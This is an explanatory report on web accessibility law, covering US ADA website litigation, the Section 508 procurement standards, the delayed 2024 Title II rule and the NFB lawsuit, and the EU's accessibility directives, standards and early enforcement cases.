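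The Ninth Circuit is the only federal appeals court that has directly decided how Title III applies to websites, according to *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*, by Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues. (Eve Hill represented disability organisations in the Domino's appeal.) Lawyers infer the other circuits' positions from related cases. The First and Seventh Circuits appear not to require a physical place, while the Third and Sixth appear to. In August 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, which is in the Third Circuit, dismissed a claim against the web hosting company GoDaddy because it deals with customers only online. *August 2026 Accessibility Legal Update* (Nakata, 2026) considers the matter more or less settled in that circuit.

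The table shows these positions next to the number of website suits that Launey and Vu (2026), two lawyers at Seyfarth, counted in each state's federal courts.

| State (circuit) | Does Title III cover an online-only business? | Federal website suits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New York (Second) | No appeals ruling; most trial judges say yes | 1,021 |
| Florida (Eleventh) | No binding ruling since Winn-Dixie | 961 |
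| Illinois (Seventh) | Probably | 585 |
| Pennsylvania (Third) | No | 137 |
| Massachusetts (First) | Probably | 57 |
| California (Ninth) | No | 4 |

Plaintiffs prefer some courts to others, but the law only partly explains where they file. Massachusetts has some of the precedents most favourable to plaintiffs but few suits. The number of suits in Florida doubled in a year without a new appeals ruling. Launey and Vu think lawyers new to the field probably account for much of the national increase.

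### What each side stands to gain or lose

As in the Target case, any damages must come from state law, because a private plaintiff can win only a court order and legal fees under Title III. In California, a violation of the ADA also automatically violates the Unruh Act, which provides damages of at least $4,000. Many federal judges there now decline to hear the state claim alongside the federal one, so plaintiffs take both claims to state court, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Filings Fall Slightly to 8,667 in 2025*. This is one reason California's figure in the table is so low.

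Even where plaintiffs can recover damages, the legal fees are usually larger. Legal Newsline's *Lawyers awarded $100K for their work on historic verdict* reports that Gil's lawyers received about $105,000 for the Winn-Dixie trial and that Gil had filed more than 100 similar suits.

The Winn-Dixie figures illustrate a defendant's choice between fighting and settling. Suppose a company that loses at trial must make a $37,000 repair and pay the plaintiff's lawyers $105,000. Losing then costs $142,000 plus the company's own legal bill, while winning costs only the legal bill. If the odds are even, fighting costs an average of $71,000 plus the legal bill. Settlements often require the repair too, in which case settling costs $37,000 plus whatever payment the plaintiff accepts. Settling is then cheaper unless the plaintiff demands over $34,000 more than the company would spend on its own lawyers.

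An expensive repair can make fighting a lawsuit cheaper than settling. Winn-Dixie estimated its repair at $250,000. At that price, fighting costs an average of $177,500 plus the legal bill, while settling costs $250,000 plus the settlement payment. Fighting is therefore cheaper on average if the legal bill exceeds the payment by less than $72,500. This assumes that winning makes the repair unnecessary, which might be true if the court rules that the ADA does not cover the site. If the court rules only that this plaintiff had no right to sue, another plaintiff can sue over the same unrepaired site the following week. Sommerfield and colleagues report that very few cases go to trial.

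### Counting the lawsuits

The two best-known counts come from organisations with an interest in the subject. Seyfarth sells legal defence, and UsableNet sells accessibility services. Seyfarth searches a court news service by keyword and then checks the results by hand, so it may miss some cases. Launey and Vu give these totals for website suits in federal courts:

| Year | Suits | Change |
|---|---|---|
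| 2017 | 814 | |
| 2018 | 2,258 | +177% |
| 2019 | 2,256 | 0% |
| 2020 | 2,523 | +12% |
| 2021 | 2,895 | +15% |
| 2022 | 3,255 | +12% |
| 2023 | 2,794 | −14% |
| 2024 | 2,452 | −12% |
| 2025 | 3,117 | +27% |

The number of website accessibility lawsuits almost tripled in 2018. The Winn-Dixie trial and the end of the federal rulemaking had come the year before, and the Ninth Circuit had not yet ruled in the Domino's case. By 2025, website cases made up 36% of all Title III suits in federal court.

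UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* (2025) also covers apps, video and the state courts of New York and California. It lists 3,195 federal and 1,919 state cases up to 15 December. The federal total is close to Seyfarth's, but UsableNet reports a slight fall in federal filings in 2025, whereas Seyfarth reports a 27% rise. Combining years from the two sources could therefore produce a misleading trend.

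Seyfarth's only published count for 2026 so far covers all Title III suits, including those about physical barriers. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) found 5,006 in the first half of the year, up from 4,575 in the first half of 2025. According to Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026), UsableNet's figures to mid-June put federal and state digital cases on course for more than 6,000 for the year. Equidox also sells accessibility products.

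A few law firms file a large part of these cases. According to Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits*, Mizrahi Kroub, Gottlieb & Associates and Stein Saks had each filed between 2,600 and somewhat over 3,000 website suits in federal court by early 2026, for a total of more than 8,300. Seyfarth's nine annual totals add up to 22,364, so their share may be above a third, though the two counts differ in method and period. Vu and colleagues give more reliable shares for two states, again for Title III suits of every kind. In the first half of 2026, one firm filed 336 of the 505 cases in Illinois, and another filed 121 of the 124 in Minnesota.

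Some plaintiffs also sue repeatedly. An earlier Barclay Damon alert listed five Stein Saks clients who had filed 166 website suits between them, including 70 that one person had filed since May 2024. Neither main series includes a national figure for the share of suits filed by repeat plaintiffs. UsableNet's often-quoted 45% is the share of 2025 federal cases filed against companies that had already been sued.

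### Standing, repairs and state laws

Judges have responded mainly through standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a personal stake in the case. Because a court order affects only the future, private plaintiffs must show that they intend to use the site again. Federal judges in New York have applied this requirement strictly since a 2022 appeals ruling, *Calcano v. Swarovski*. Website suits in the state's federal courts fell from 2,560 in 2022 to 1,021 in 2025, partly because plaintiffs moved to state courts.

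Nakata describes two conflicting decisions from August 2026. In New York, a blind man named Fernandez sued Buffalo Billfold, a leather goods shop. The judge concluded from his testimony that he was "merely a 'tester'" who checked sites for compliance, and that no jury could believe he meant to go back for the Brazilian leather he said he wanted, because the shop had never sold it. In Florida, a blind tester sued a clothing shop, which did not defend itself, and the judge accepted his statement that he planned to visit "in the near future". Nakata asks how a blind customer is supposed to find out what a shop sells without searching its website. The New York approach seems to protect a shop for having a narrow range of goods, which has nothing to do with whether its site works.

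Another New York ruling gives companies a better reason to act, because it shows that a documented repair can end a case, at least in that court. Vu and colleagues report that a federal judge dismissed a suit as moot after the company submitted evidence of "commercially reasonable" steps to make its site accessible and the plaintiff offered nothing in reply.

Some states have passed laws to discourage serial suits. Kansas passed one on abusive website litigation in 2023, and Missouri has adopted a similar law. Vu and colleagues found no cases brought under the Kansas law, but Kansas already had few website suits. A state cannot take away the right to sue under a federal statute, so these laws can at most make suing riskier.

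### Enforcement or a tax?

Disability organisations defend private lawsuits, arguing that businesses face hardly any other enforcement. The Justice Department did little about websites between 2017 and late 2021. Its 2022 guidance set no technical standard, and Sommerfield and colleagues expect little enforcement under the current administration. Private plaintiffs filed 3,117 suits in one year, more than a public agency with limited staff could have brought. Even if each suit had targeted a different site among the million most visited, they would have reached only about one in 320.

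Business groups see the lawsuits as a tax that goes to lawyers. Domino's told the court twice that Robles was "a serial litigant who files lawsuits for money". Bernal disregarded the remark because it did not contradict the facts. A site that doesn't work with a screen reader is just as unusable for someone who sues often. Some clients of Vu and colleagues' firm raise a stronger objection, asking why they should fix their sites if someone will probably sue them anyway. UsableNet counted 1,416 suits in 2025 against companies that had installed accessibility widgets, cheap add-ons that usually leave the faults in the underlying code. UsableNet sells an alternative to widgets, but Sommerfield and colleagues also advise against them.

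The high share of companies sued more than once fits both accounts. Some probably paid the first plaintiff and repaired nothing. Others may have fixed their sites and then broken them again, which is easy to do when a site changes several times a day, as Domino's site did. Neither Seyfarth nor UsableNet tracks what happened to the sites, so the filing counts don't show how many suits led to a repair.

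Each side has proposed a remedy to Congress. Several bills would make plaintiffs notify a business and give it time to fix its site before they could sue. Disability organisations object that this would prolong the barriers, since a company could safely do nothing until it received a notice. The National Federation of the Blind supports a bipartisan bill, introduced in May 2025, that would cover online-only businesses and require the Justice Department to issue a technical standard within two years. The bill would also keep the right to sue and give businesses no grace period while the standard is being written.

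## The US federal rules: government purchasing, and state and local websites

While judges disagreed about business websites, two federal regulations adopted WCAG for governments. The first has required WCAG 2.0 since 2018 for the technology that federal agencies buy and use. The second covers the websites and apps of state and local governments. The Justice Department began work on it in 2010, issued it in 2024 and postponed it in 2026, four days before the first deadline.

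### Section 508: accessibility as a condition of sale

In 1986 Congress added Section 508 to the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans disability discrimination in federal programmes. The new section covered electronic equipment that agencies bought, but it had no enforcement mechanism and little effect. Congress rewrote it in 1998. It now covers technology that agencies develop, buy, maintain or use, and it protects members of the public as well as federal employees. Disabled people can file a complaint against an agency that breaks it, or sue. Congress also told the Access Board, a small federal agency that writes accessibility standards, to specify what counts as accessible technology.

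The Access Board published its standards in December 2000, about nineteen months after WCAG 1.0 appeared. It described eleven of its sixteen website rules as consistent with Priority One, the lowest level of WCAG, and the other five differed from W3C's text. So part of WCAG became federal law quite early, though in the Board's own wording.

The Board's text fell behind when W3C replaced WCAG 1.0 with WCAG 2.0 in 2008. An advisory committee had started on a revision in 2006, and the Board finished it in January 2017, two days before the Obama administration ended. This time the Board adopted WCAG 2.0 itself, at Levels A and AA, and applied most of the same criteria to software and electronic documents. Agencies had until January 2018 to comply, and W3C published WCAG 2.1 five months later.

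Section 508 limits what federal agencies may buy. Companies may still make and sell software that ignores WCAG, but they may lose the federal government as a customer. An agency that wants a new payroll system, for example, must include the accessibility standards in its invitation to bid. Bidders explain how far their products meet the standards. If no product on the market meets them fully, the agency must buy the one that comes closest, unless an exception such as undue burden applies. The winning bidder's promises can then become terms of its contract.

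Bidders usually answer with an accessibility conformance report, a table with a row for each success criterion. In each row, the vendor enters "supports", "partially supports" or "does not support" and adds an explanation. A vendor whose menus use the grey with a contrast ratio of 4.48 would enter "partially supports" for the contrast criterion and name the menus. Most vendors fill in the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, a standard form from a trade body, the Information Technology Industry Council. Despite the form's name, a company that declines to complete one will struggle to sell to the government.

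The vendor assesses its own product's accessibility, and an agency without skilled testers has little choice but to accept the result. A blind employee who can't use the payroll system can take action against the agency under Section 508, but not against the company that built it. Only the agency, or a losing bidder who protests that the winner's product did not meet the requirements, can put pressure on the vendor. Many agencies still don't meet the standards.

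The practice of requiring accessibility through purchasing has spread beyond federal agencies. *Title II Accessibility*, a guide for government lawyers on the trade site Accessibility.com, advises states, cities and public universities to request conformance reports from their suppliers and to write accessibility into their purchasing terms. A company that sells the same software to a federal agency, a university and a bank is also unlikely to build an inaccessible version for the bank.

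### Fourteen years of rulemaking under Title II

Title II of the ADA, rather than Section 508, applies to state and local governments. Congress directed the Attorney General to write regulations for Title II. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it issues a final one. On complicated subjects, it may first publish an advance notice, in which it asks questions without proposing a text.

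The Justice Department published an advance notice on websites in July 2010, covering both governments and businesses. It announced in 2015 that it would write separate rules for the two, and in 2016 it published a supplement covering only governments. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), which later postponed the rule, reports that some commenters wanted governments to comply immediately, while the City of Portland asked for ten years.

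In December 2017, under the first Trump administration, the Department withdrew both notices. It said it was still evaluating whether specific web standards were "necessary and appropriate".

Members of Congress worried about lawsuits against businesses then asked the Justice Department to clarify the law. In a September 2018 letter to Congressman Ted Budd, Assistant Attorney General Stephen Boyd confirmed that the ADA applied to the websites of businesses open to the public. But without a regulation, he wrote, businesses had flexibility in how they complied, and failing to meet a voluntary technical standard did not necessarily mean breaking the law. Plaintiffs and defendants could both cite the letter. In the Domino's case a few months later, the Ninth Circuit took much the same position as Boyd.

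In March 2022, under the Biden administration, the Department published guidance listing common barriers, such as poor contrast, missing captions and forms that only work with a mouse. It described WCAG and the Section 508 standards as helpful, but repeated that businesses and governments could choose how to comply. The guidance had no legal force, so, like the 2018 letter, it didn't make WCAG binding.

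By then federal officials had some evidence that encouragement was not enough. In 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) "strongly encourage[d]" the organisations it funds, such as hospitals, clinics and social services, to adopt WCAG 2.0 AA. In 2023 it concluded that this, together with enforcement actions by several agencies, had not removed widespread barriers. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) cites that finding in a lawsuit against HHS and the Justice Department, along with the Justice Department's own 2024 conclusion that a general duty plus optional technical standards had failed to produce equal access.

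The Justice Department proposed a rule in August 2023, with 67 questions for the public, and received about 345 comments. It published the final rule on 24 April 2024.

### What the 2024 rule requires

The rule requires the websites and mobile apps of state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 Level AA. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had two years to comply. Smaller governments had three years, as did special districts, bodies with a narrow function such as water supply.

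The rule applies to anything a government provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". If a city uses a private company's app for parking payments, the city is responsible when a blind person can't use it to pay. The city's practical remedy is to require in the contract that the app meet WCAG 2.1 AA, so the rule affects private software companies in much the same way as Section 508 does.

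Five kinds of content are exempt:

- archived web pages that a government keeps only for reference or record-keeping;
- documents such as PDFs posted before the compliance date, unless people still need them to use a service;
- posts by outsiders, such as residents' comments, unless they post on the government's behalf;
- password-protected documents about one person, such as a water bill;
- social media posts from before the compliance date.

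Disability groups opposed the exemptions for older documents and for individualized ones. The Department kept both, and added one for social media at governments' request. It dropped a proposed exemption for some course materials at public schools and universities. A government does not have to meet a requirement that would fundamentally alter a service or impose an undue burden, but its head or a designee must give the reasons in writing. A small failure is also excused if the government shows that the failure has minimal impact on people's ability to use the site.

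WCAG 2.2 was already six months old when the Department issued the rule. Many advocates wanted the rule to require it, partly because it added criteria for people with cognitive disabilities. According to the National Federation of the Blind's summary, the Department replied that 2.1 offered the best balance for governments, web developers and others in the industry. Timing probably mattered too, because the 2023 proposal had named 2.1 and W3C published 2.2 just as the comment period was ending. Federal regulations can incorporate only a fixed edition of an outside document, so the Department could not require whichever version was latest and instead specified the June 2018 text of 2.1. Federal agencies therefore follow WCAG 2.0, cities are due to follow 2.1, and W3C recommends 2.2.

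The Department estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $1.5 to $1.9 billion a year, and that compliance would cost governments less than 1% of their revenue on average.

### The postponement of April 2026

In April 2025 the White House budget office asked the public which federal rules to repeal. A group of higher education associations replied that complying with the web rule would take significant money and staff time, and asked for a delay or more information. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, a federal office that also speaks for small governments, said the Department had underestimated the costs to those governments. Later requests came from school associations, one of which had surveyed 60 members, and from a congressman concerned about science and maths teaching materials. Accessibility organisations and the NFB wrote in support of the rule.

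By September 2025 the Department was planning to reconsider whether parts of the rule "could be made less costly", according to Launey and Vu (2025). But on 20 April 2026 it published an interim final rule instead of a proposal. An interim final rule takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. This one moved both compliance dates back by about a year.

The Department's main reason was that governments weren't ready. It said it had overestimated both their staff and the available technology. Generative AI in particular could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale, which left more of the work to people. Governments were also using AI to produce new content that might be inaccessible.

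The Department of Justice was also concerned that governments that missed the deadline could be sued, since Title II allows private people to sue for a court order and legal fees. It suggested that "international actors" might fund suits to disrupt American governments, though the two publications it cited for this discuss foreign influence on litigation in general. The private right of action also limited the Department's own options. Agencies can often stop enforcing a rule they dislike, but the Department wrote that it "does not have the option to take no enforcement action", because others could still sue. To relieve the governments, it had to amend the rule in public, give reasons and defend them in court.

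The Department also argued that WCAG itself left governments without fair notice of what the law required. The June 2018 text is fixed, but it links to explanatory pages that W3C keeps updating, and a banner at the top reads "This version is outdated!" The National Federation of the Blind replies that the 2024 rule names the exact edition, links to it permanently and excludes later ones. The Federation's argument is stronger on the criteria themselves, since W3C can't change the 4.5:1 contrast ratio by editing an explanatory page. But the explanatory pages do affect borderline cases. For example, W3C uses one of them to say that 4.499 does not round up to a pass. The Department could have dealt with this in less than a year by declaring the explanatory pages non-binding.

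The Department valued the savings from the delay at $2.775 billion over ten years. It assumed that governments would spend $16.9 billion in the first year and $2.0 billion in each later year, and it discounted future costs by 7% a year. Delaying the first-year cost by a year reduces its present value from $15.84 billion to $14.80 billion, which saves about $1.04 billion. The other $1.74 billion, almost two thirds of the total, is saved because the ten-year period now includes eight years of spending on keeping sites accessible instead of nine. Disabled residents lose that year of access. The Department also postponed the whole first-year cost, as if no government had spent any of it yet.

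The Department said it couldn't quantify the loss of benefits from the delay. But in its 2024 analysis, it estimated that compliance dates a year later than the original ones would produce net benefits of $1.3 billion a year, below the range for the original dates.

### The objections and the lawsuit

The Department argued that the delay might help disabled people, because governments would spend their money on repairs instead of litigation. An advocate quoted in Disability Scoop's *Trump Administration Casts Doubt On New ADA Rules* (2026) answered that each year of delay is another year in which blind people cannot apply for benefits they are owed.

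Representatives of the National Federation of the Blind (NFB) had met Justice Department officials three times to try to prevent the delay, according to the NFB's *Braille Monitor July 2026* (2026). On 21 May the NFB sued the Justice Department in federal court in Maryland, along with HHS, which had postponed a similar rule. Jenkins and Vu (2026) of Seyfarth report that the NFB wants the court to set the delays aside and restore the original deadlines.

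A major issue in the case is whether the Justice Department had "good cause" to skip advance comments. The law allows this when taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Department said it had found new information in the months before the deadline and had no time to consult. The NFB points out that the two letters to the budget office dated from May 2025 and were public. It adds that the universities were preparing to comply, according to their letter, and that many of the same associations had cited the same burdens in 2023.

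The Department's two justifications are also hard to reconcile. It relied on new information to explain why the dates had to move, but it said another round of comments was unnecessary partly because the considerations were "materially identical" to those in the earlier rulemaking. Its claim that it lacked time is even less convincing because it planned in September 2025 to reconsider the rule, and so had about seven months to propose new dates. A court could still accept that the deadline was by then too close for the Department to do anything else.

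The NFB has asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The case was still pending on 10 November 2026, according to *Title II Accessibility*.

In June, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Recommends that DOJ Withdraw ADA Accessibility Rule for Small Governments* (2026) urged the Department to go further and withdraw the rule, arguing that Congress had never clearly authorised regulation of websites. If the rule stays, the Office wants an exemption for governments with fewer than 10,000 people. It also warned that some small governments were removing information or shutting down their sites to avoid the cost and legal risk, which deprives everyone of those resources. The argument about authority relies on recent Supreme Court decisions that limit federal agencies. But the ADA expressly directs the Attorney General to write regulations for Title II, so the dispute would be about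 whether that instruction extends to websites.

The Department has said it may propose substantive changes to the rule during the extra year, and it has not ruled out further delays. If neither happens, it expects to apply the rule on the new dates.

### What changed and what did not

HHS issued its own rule in May 2024 under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans discrimination by anyone who receives federal funds. The rule used the same standard, WCAG 2.1 AA, and covered private hospitals and clinics as well as public ones. On 7 May 2026, again four days before the first deadline, HHS announced a one-year delay. Duane Morris' *Health and Human Services Follows Department of Justice's Lead* (2026) reports that HHS cited consistency with the Justice Department and the difficulties of community health centres and smaller hospitals. Reed Smith's *OCR extends digital accessibility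 compliance dates under Section 504* reports that HHS also plans to review its requirements further.

| Who must comply | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Governments serving 50,000 people or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| HHS-funded organisations with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
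| HHS-funded organisations with fewer than 15 employees | 10 May 2027 | May 2028 |

The delays moved these dates but did not change the statutes, so people who cannot use a government's website because it is inaccessible can still sue. The Department of Justice repeated in April that governments' duty under Title II applies to websites and apps "regardless of the compliance dates". Jenkins and Vu mention NFB members who could not complete an unemployment application, register a business or enrol in a class because of inaccessible sites.

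But they have to prove more during the delay. Suppose a county's benefits form uses the grey text with a contrast ratio of 4.48. Once the rule applies, a resident with low vision can show a violation by measuring the contrast, and the county would have to prove that the failure had minimal impact. Until then, she must show that the form kept her from the service or communicated with her less effectively than with others. The delay has postponed the rule's precision but left obligation and delegation as high as before.

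The exemptions for older documents and social media posts depend on the compliance date, so the delay also permanently extends them to another year of material. A county newsletter posted as an inaccessible PDF in December 2026 would have had to comply under the original date, but is now exempt unless residents need it to use a service.

Businesses still have no technical rule. The Justice Department has not revived the part of its 2010 project that concerned them. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) treats a rule under Title III as a future possibility. The Department's regulatory agenda lists a review of its existing Title III regulations, but this is a routine review that the law requires every ten years, and its date is "To Be Determined".

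## The European Union: from guidelines to the European Accessibility Act

The European Union (EU) relied on legislation, whereas in the United States lawsuits came first and businesses still have no technical rule to follow. EU governments missed voluntary targets for about a decade. The EU then passed two laws, in 2016 and 2019, supported by a technical standard that contains WCAG. Disability associations brought the first court cases under the 2019 law in November 2025, a few months after it began to apply.

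### Targets without a law

In March 2002 the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, adopted a non-binding resolution that called on governments to apply W3C's guidelines to public websites. Three years later, a survey for the British government tested 436 public service websites across the EU. Only 3% met Level A, the lowest level of WCAG 1.0.

In a declaration signed in Riga in June 2006, ministers from 34 European countries promised to make all public websites accessible by 2010, in line with W3C's guidelines. They also promised to halve the gap in internet use between the general population and groups at risk of exclusion, such as older and disabled people. In December 2012, two years after the deadline, the European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated that only a third of public sector websites were fully accessible. The survey and the estimate used different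 methods, so their figures can't be compared to measure progress, but both are far below the target.

The Riga promise was precise, since it had a deadline and a published test, but it was weak on obligation and delegation. A blind resident whose town council missed the 2010 deadline could not sue the council under the declaration.

### A standard for public buyers

Meanwhile, in December 2005, the Commission issued Mandate 376, a formal request to Europe's three official standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It asked for accessibility requirements that public authorities could put into their tenders, much as American agencies did under Section 508. Quadient's *European accessibility laws and standards* dates the resulting standard, EN 301 549, to 2014, more than eight years after the request. Its original title described the requirements as "suitable for public procurement", according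 to the encyclopedia entry *EN 301 549*.

EN 301 549 covers websites and many other technologies, including cash machines, ticket machines, phones, software and documents, according to the European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*. For web pages, the standard uses the A and AA criteria from WCAG, taken from version 2.0 in the 2014 edition and version 2.1 in the 2018 edition. W3C's text was now part of an official European standard, but buyers could still ignore it because, as the Forum notes, a standard stays voluntary until a legal text refers to it.

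### How a harmonised standard works

An EU directive sets requirements that each member state must write into its own law. Legislators usually state these requirements in general terms, and the Commission asks the standards bodies for the technical detail. The Commission then checks the resulting standard against the directive. If it passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities must then presume that a product or service meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity.

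The 2019 directive requires websites to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, the four headings under which WCAG 2 groups its criteria. The directive gives no contrast ratio, but the standard does, through WCAG. If a shop uses the grey with a ratio of 4.54 and meets all the other applicable criteria, its site is presumed to comply, and an authority that still thinks the site is inaccessible has to prove it. A shop that uses the grey with a ratio of 4.48 loses the presumption for that requirement. It has not automatically broken the law, but it must show in some other way that its text is perceivable. The EU's AI Act uses a similar mechanism.

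The arrangement makes updates easier. The US Justice Department would need another rulemaking to move its rule beyond WCAG 2.1, whereas the Commission can cite a new edition of the standard without reopening the directive. However, companies then depend on a timetable that the legislature doesn't control.

### Public bodies: the Web Accessibility Directive

The Commission proposed a law on public websites in December 2012, and the EU adopted it as the Web Accessibility Directive in October 2016. The directive covers the websites and apps of public sector bodies. New sites had to comply by September 2019, older ones by September 2020 and apps by June 2021.

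Each body must publish an accessibility statement listing the parts of its site that are not accessible and explaining why. The statement must also tell users how to report a problem and where to complain if the body does not deal with it. Governments must test a sample of sites and report the results to the Commission every three years. The Commission cited the 2021 edition of EN 301 549 for this directive in August 2021, as iTeh Standards' *EN 301549:2021* (2021) records.

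The exemptions resemble those in the American rule of 2024. France's list appears in DINUM's *RGAA v4.1.2*, the French government's method for testing against the European requirements. It includes live video, recordings published before 23 September 2020 and third-party material that the organisation concerned neither paid for nor controls. Online maps are also exempt, but the essential information in maps meant for navigation must be available in an accessible form.

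France had gone further than the directive. In 2018 it extended a 2005 disability law on public websites to companies with a turnover above €250 million. Lainey Feingold's office, LFLegal, puts the maximum penalty at €20,000 per site per year. But the government showed little interest in using its powers. According to a document from the Tribunal administratif de Paris, an association asked the authorities to enforce the law and got no answer. In December 2021 it wrote again, this time to the minister responsible for disabled people, who had the power to impose the fine. The minister did not reply, which counted as a refusal, and the association asked the court to annul that refusal.

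### Businesses: the European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act (EAA), adopted in April 2019, is also a directive, despite its name. It has applied to businesses since 28 June 2025 and covers only listed products and services. The products include computers, smartphones, e-readers and self-service machines such as cash machines. The services include consumer banking, e-books, passenger transport information and online shopping. As Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Understanding French Website Accessibility Laws* (2026) explains, the test for online shopping is whether a consumer uses the site or app to conclude a contract. This includes a hotel that takes bookings on its website, but not a manufacturer that sells only to other companies.

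The American argument over whether a website is a "place" therefore doesn't arise under this law. Companies based outside the EU must also comply if they sell to consumers there.

Service providers with fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million are exempt. A larger company can refuse a requirement that would fundamentally alter its product or service or impose a disproportionate burden. To claim such a burden, it must compare the net cost of compliance with its overall costs and turnover, and with the likely benefit to disabled people. It must keep the assessment and notify the authority. An American business, by contrast, can wait until someone sues before it argues undue burden.

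The directive also includes transition periods. According to LPA Law (2026), anything already on the market before 28 June 2025 can stay in use until 28 June 2030 unless its owner substantially modifies it. Member states can also let existing self-service machines run to the end of their useful life, for up to 20 years. A cash machine installed in 2024 could therefore remain inaccessible until 2044. A shop's website changes much more often than a cash machine, so the transition period probably protects it less.

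Consumers can go to court under national law, and associations can act on their behalf or support them. The EAA gives both public authorities and private parties a role in enforcement, but each country decides how they carry it out.

### The revised standard

The duty took effect before the harmonised standard was ready. The Commission had cited the 2021 edition of EN 301 549 only for public sector websites, so it asked for a revision that would also support the EAA. The draft revision, ETSI's *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2025), appeared in November 2025, five months after businesses had to start complying. Some countries voted against it, according to meeting notes by the Nordic Accessibility Community Group (2026).

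The standards bodies published the final text, version 4.1.1, on 2 September 2026. It replaces WCAG 2.1 with WCAG 2.2 and has an annex linking its clauses to the EAA's requirements. The National Disability Authority (2026), an Irish state body, expects the Commission to cite the new version in the Official Journal on 16 December 2026. *EAA* (Wilson, 2026), a review of the law's first year, describes the change to WCAG 2.2 as having happened in September, but publication alone has no legal effect. If the Commission keeps to the expected date, businesses will have been bound by the EAA for almost 18 months without a standard that gives them a presumption of conformity.

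That gap has affected enforcement in Denmark. The Danish authority told the Nordic group that it was monitoring 86 websites but would take no active enforcement measures until the harmonised standards were in place. It also said it would not ask for or evaluate the documents behind a claim of undue burden, so a company in Denmark can in practice excuse itself from the requirements. The group called this an "unfortunate loophole".

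### What the authorities have done

Member states had until 28 June 2022 to pass their own versions of the EAA. Most missed the deadline. France, for example, passed its law in March 2023. In July 2022 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 24 of the 27 member states. In these proceedings, the Commission sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and can finally take the country to the EU's Court of Justice. The process can take years. It works best against governments that have passed no law, because it is harder to prove that an existing law is too narrow.

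The national authorities that businesses deal with have mostly asked questions and set deadlines. *The European Accessibility Act, 15 Months In* (Davis, 2026) reports fewer large penalties than commentators had predicted.

| Country | Action under the EAA |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Reviews of large online shops since October 2025, covering the homepage, a product page and the search function; 39 sites by March 2026 |
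| Netherlands | Companies reported their own failures until October 2025; audits followed |
| Germany | A joint authority of the federal states, open since September 2025, scans sites with automated tools |
| Italy | Since May 2026, a deadline for repairs first, then formal proceedings |
| France | The consumer authority has begun checking shopping sites |
| Denmark | Monitoring and dialogue only |

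According to Deboisière (2026) in *Accessibilité numérique*, the French authority expects its first results in early 2027. Penalties differ by country. German law allows fines of up to €100,000, and Ireland can also prosecute company officers.

The largest penalty commentators cite comes from Norway, which is not an EU member but follows many EU rules. The Norwegian authority charged a public health portal 50,000 kroner (about €4,500) for each day its accessibility failures continued. As Davis points out, the portal belongs to the public sector and falls under different rules, so the case is weak evidence of how regulators will treat shops.

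German practice shows a drawback of self-reporting. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that companies that told the German authority in 2025 about inaccessible parts of their sites are now receiving follow-up questions. The authority treats such admissions as signs of risk. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means the authority questions honest companies first, while a company that reported nothing may go unnoticed until there is a scan or a complaint.

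German companies may face more immediate pressure from rivals. Under competition law, a competitor or an association can send a company a warning letter (*Abmahnung*). The letter typically demands that the company stop the breach, promise to pay a penalty for any repeat, and cover the sender's legal costs. If the company refuses, the sender can sue without waiting for the authority. Taylor Wessing describes "some warning letters" in the early months, and Silktide (2026), which sells accessibility software, describes a steady stream. Neither gives a number, so these letters can't yet be compared with the American wave of lawsuits.

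Customers are another source of pressure. Davis reports that many software companies first encountered the law when a client's legal or purchasing team asked for proof of accessibility. CEN-CENELEC's *A rare "triple logo" Technical Report advancing accessible ICT procurement in Europe* (2026) describes a new joint guide from the three standards bodies that helps public buyers with such questions.

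### The French retailers

Two French associations, apiDV and Droit Pluriel, acted without waiting for the authorities. They collected accounts from visually impaired shoppers and had blind and partially sighted testers audit shopping sites. In July 2025, nine days after the EAA began to apply, they sent formal notices to four food retailers (Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard Surgelés), demanding that they make their sites accessible by 1 September. The retailers missed the deadline, and in November the associations went to court under a fast-track procedure for stopping ongoing harm.

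The Auchan case produced the first ruling in the EU under a national version of the EAA. On 5 May 2026 a court in Lille dismissed the case because of Auchan's size. Silktide reports that the court nonetheless called the site's accessibility "fairly low" and noted serious failures in about two thirds of the areas the associations had audited.

France has two overlapping laws with different thresholds. The 2005 law applies to companies above €250 million in turnover, while the EAA exempts only very small firms. The French provision that implements the EAA applies "without prejudice to" the 2005 law, which the Lille judge took to mean that the older threshold still governed. Auchan's online subsidiary, which the associations had sued, had a turnover of €144 million in 2024, so the judge held that it had no duty.

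Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner lists several arguments the judge could have used to reach the opposite result. The phrase could preserve the older law only where that law is broader, since it covers all public websites and not only online shops. A later or more specific law normally prevails over an earlier or more general one. National courts must also, as far as possible, interpret national law to achieve a directive's purpose. The last argument seems the strongest, because under the Lille reading France would exempt companies up to 125 times larger than the EAA's €2 million limit. The associations have appealed to the court in Douai, which could refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

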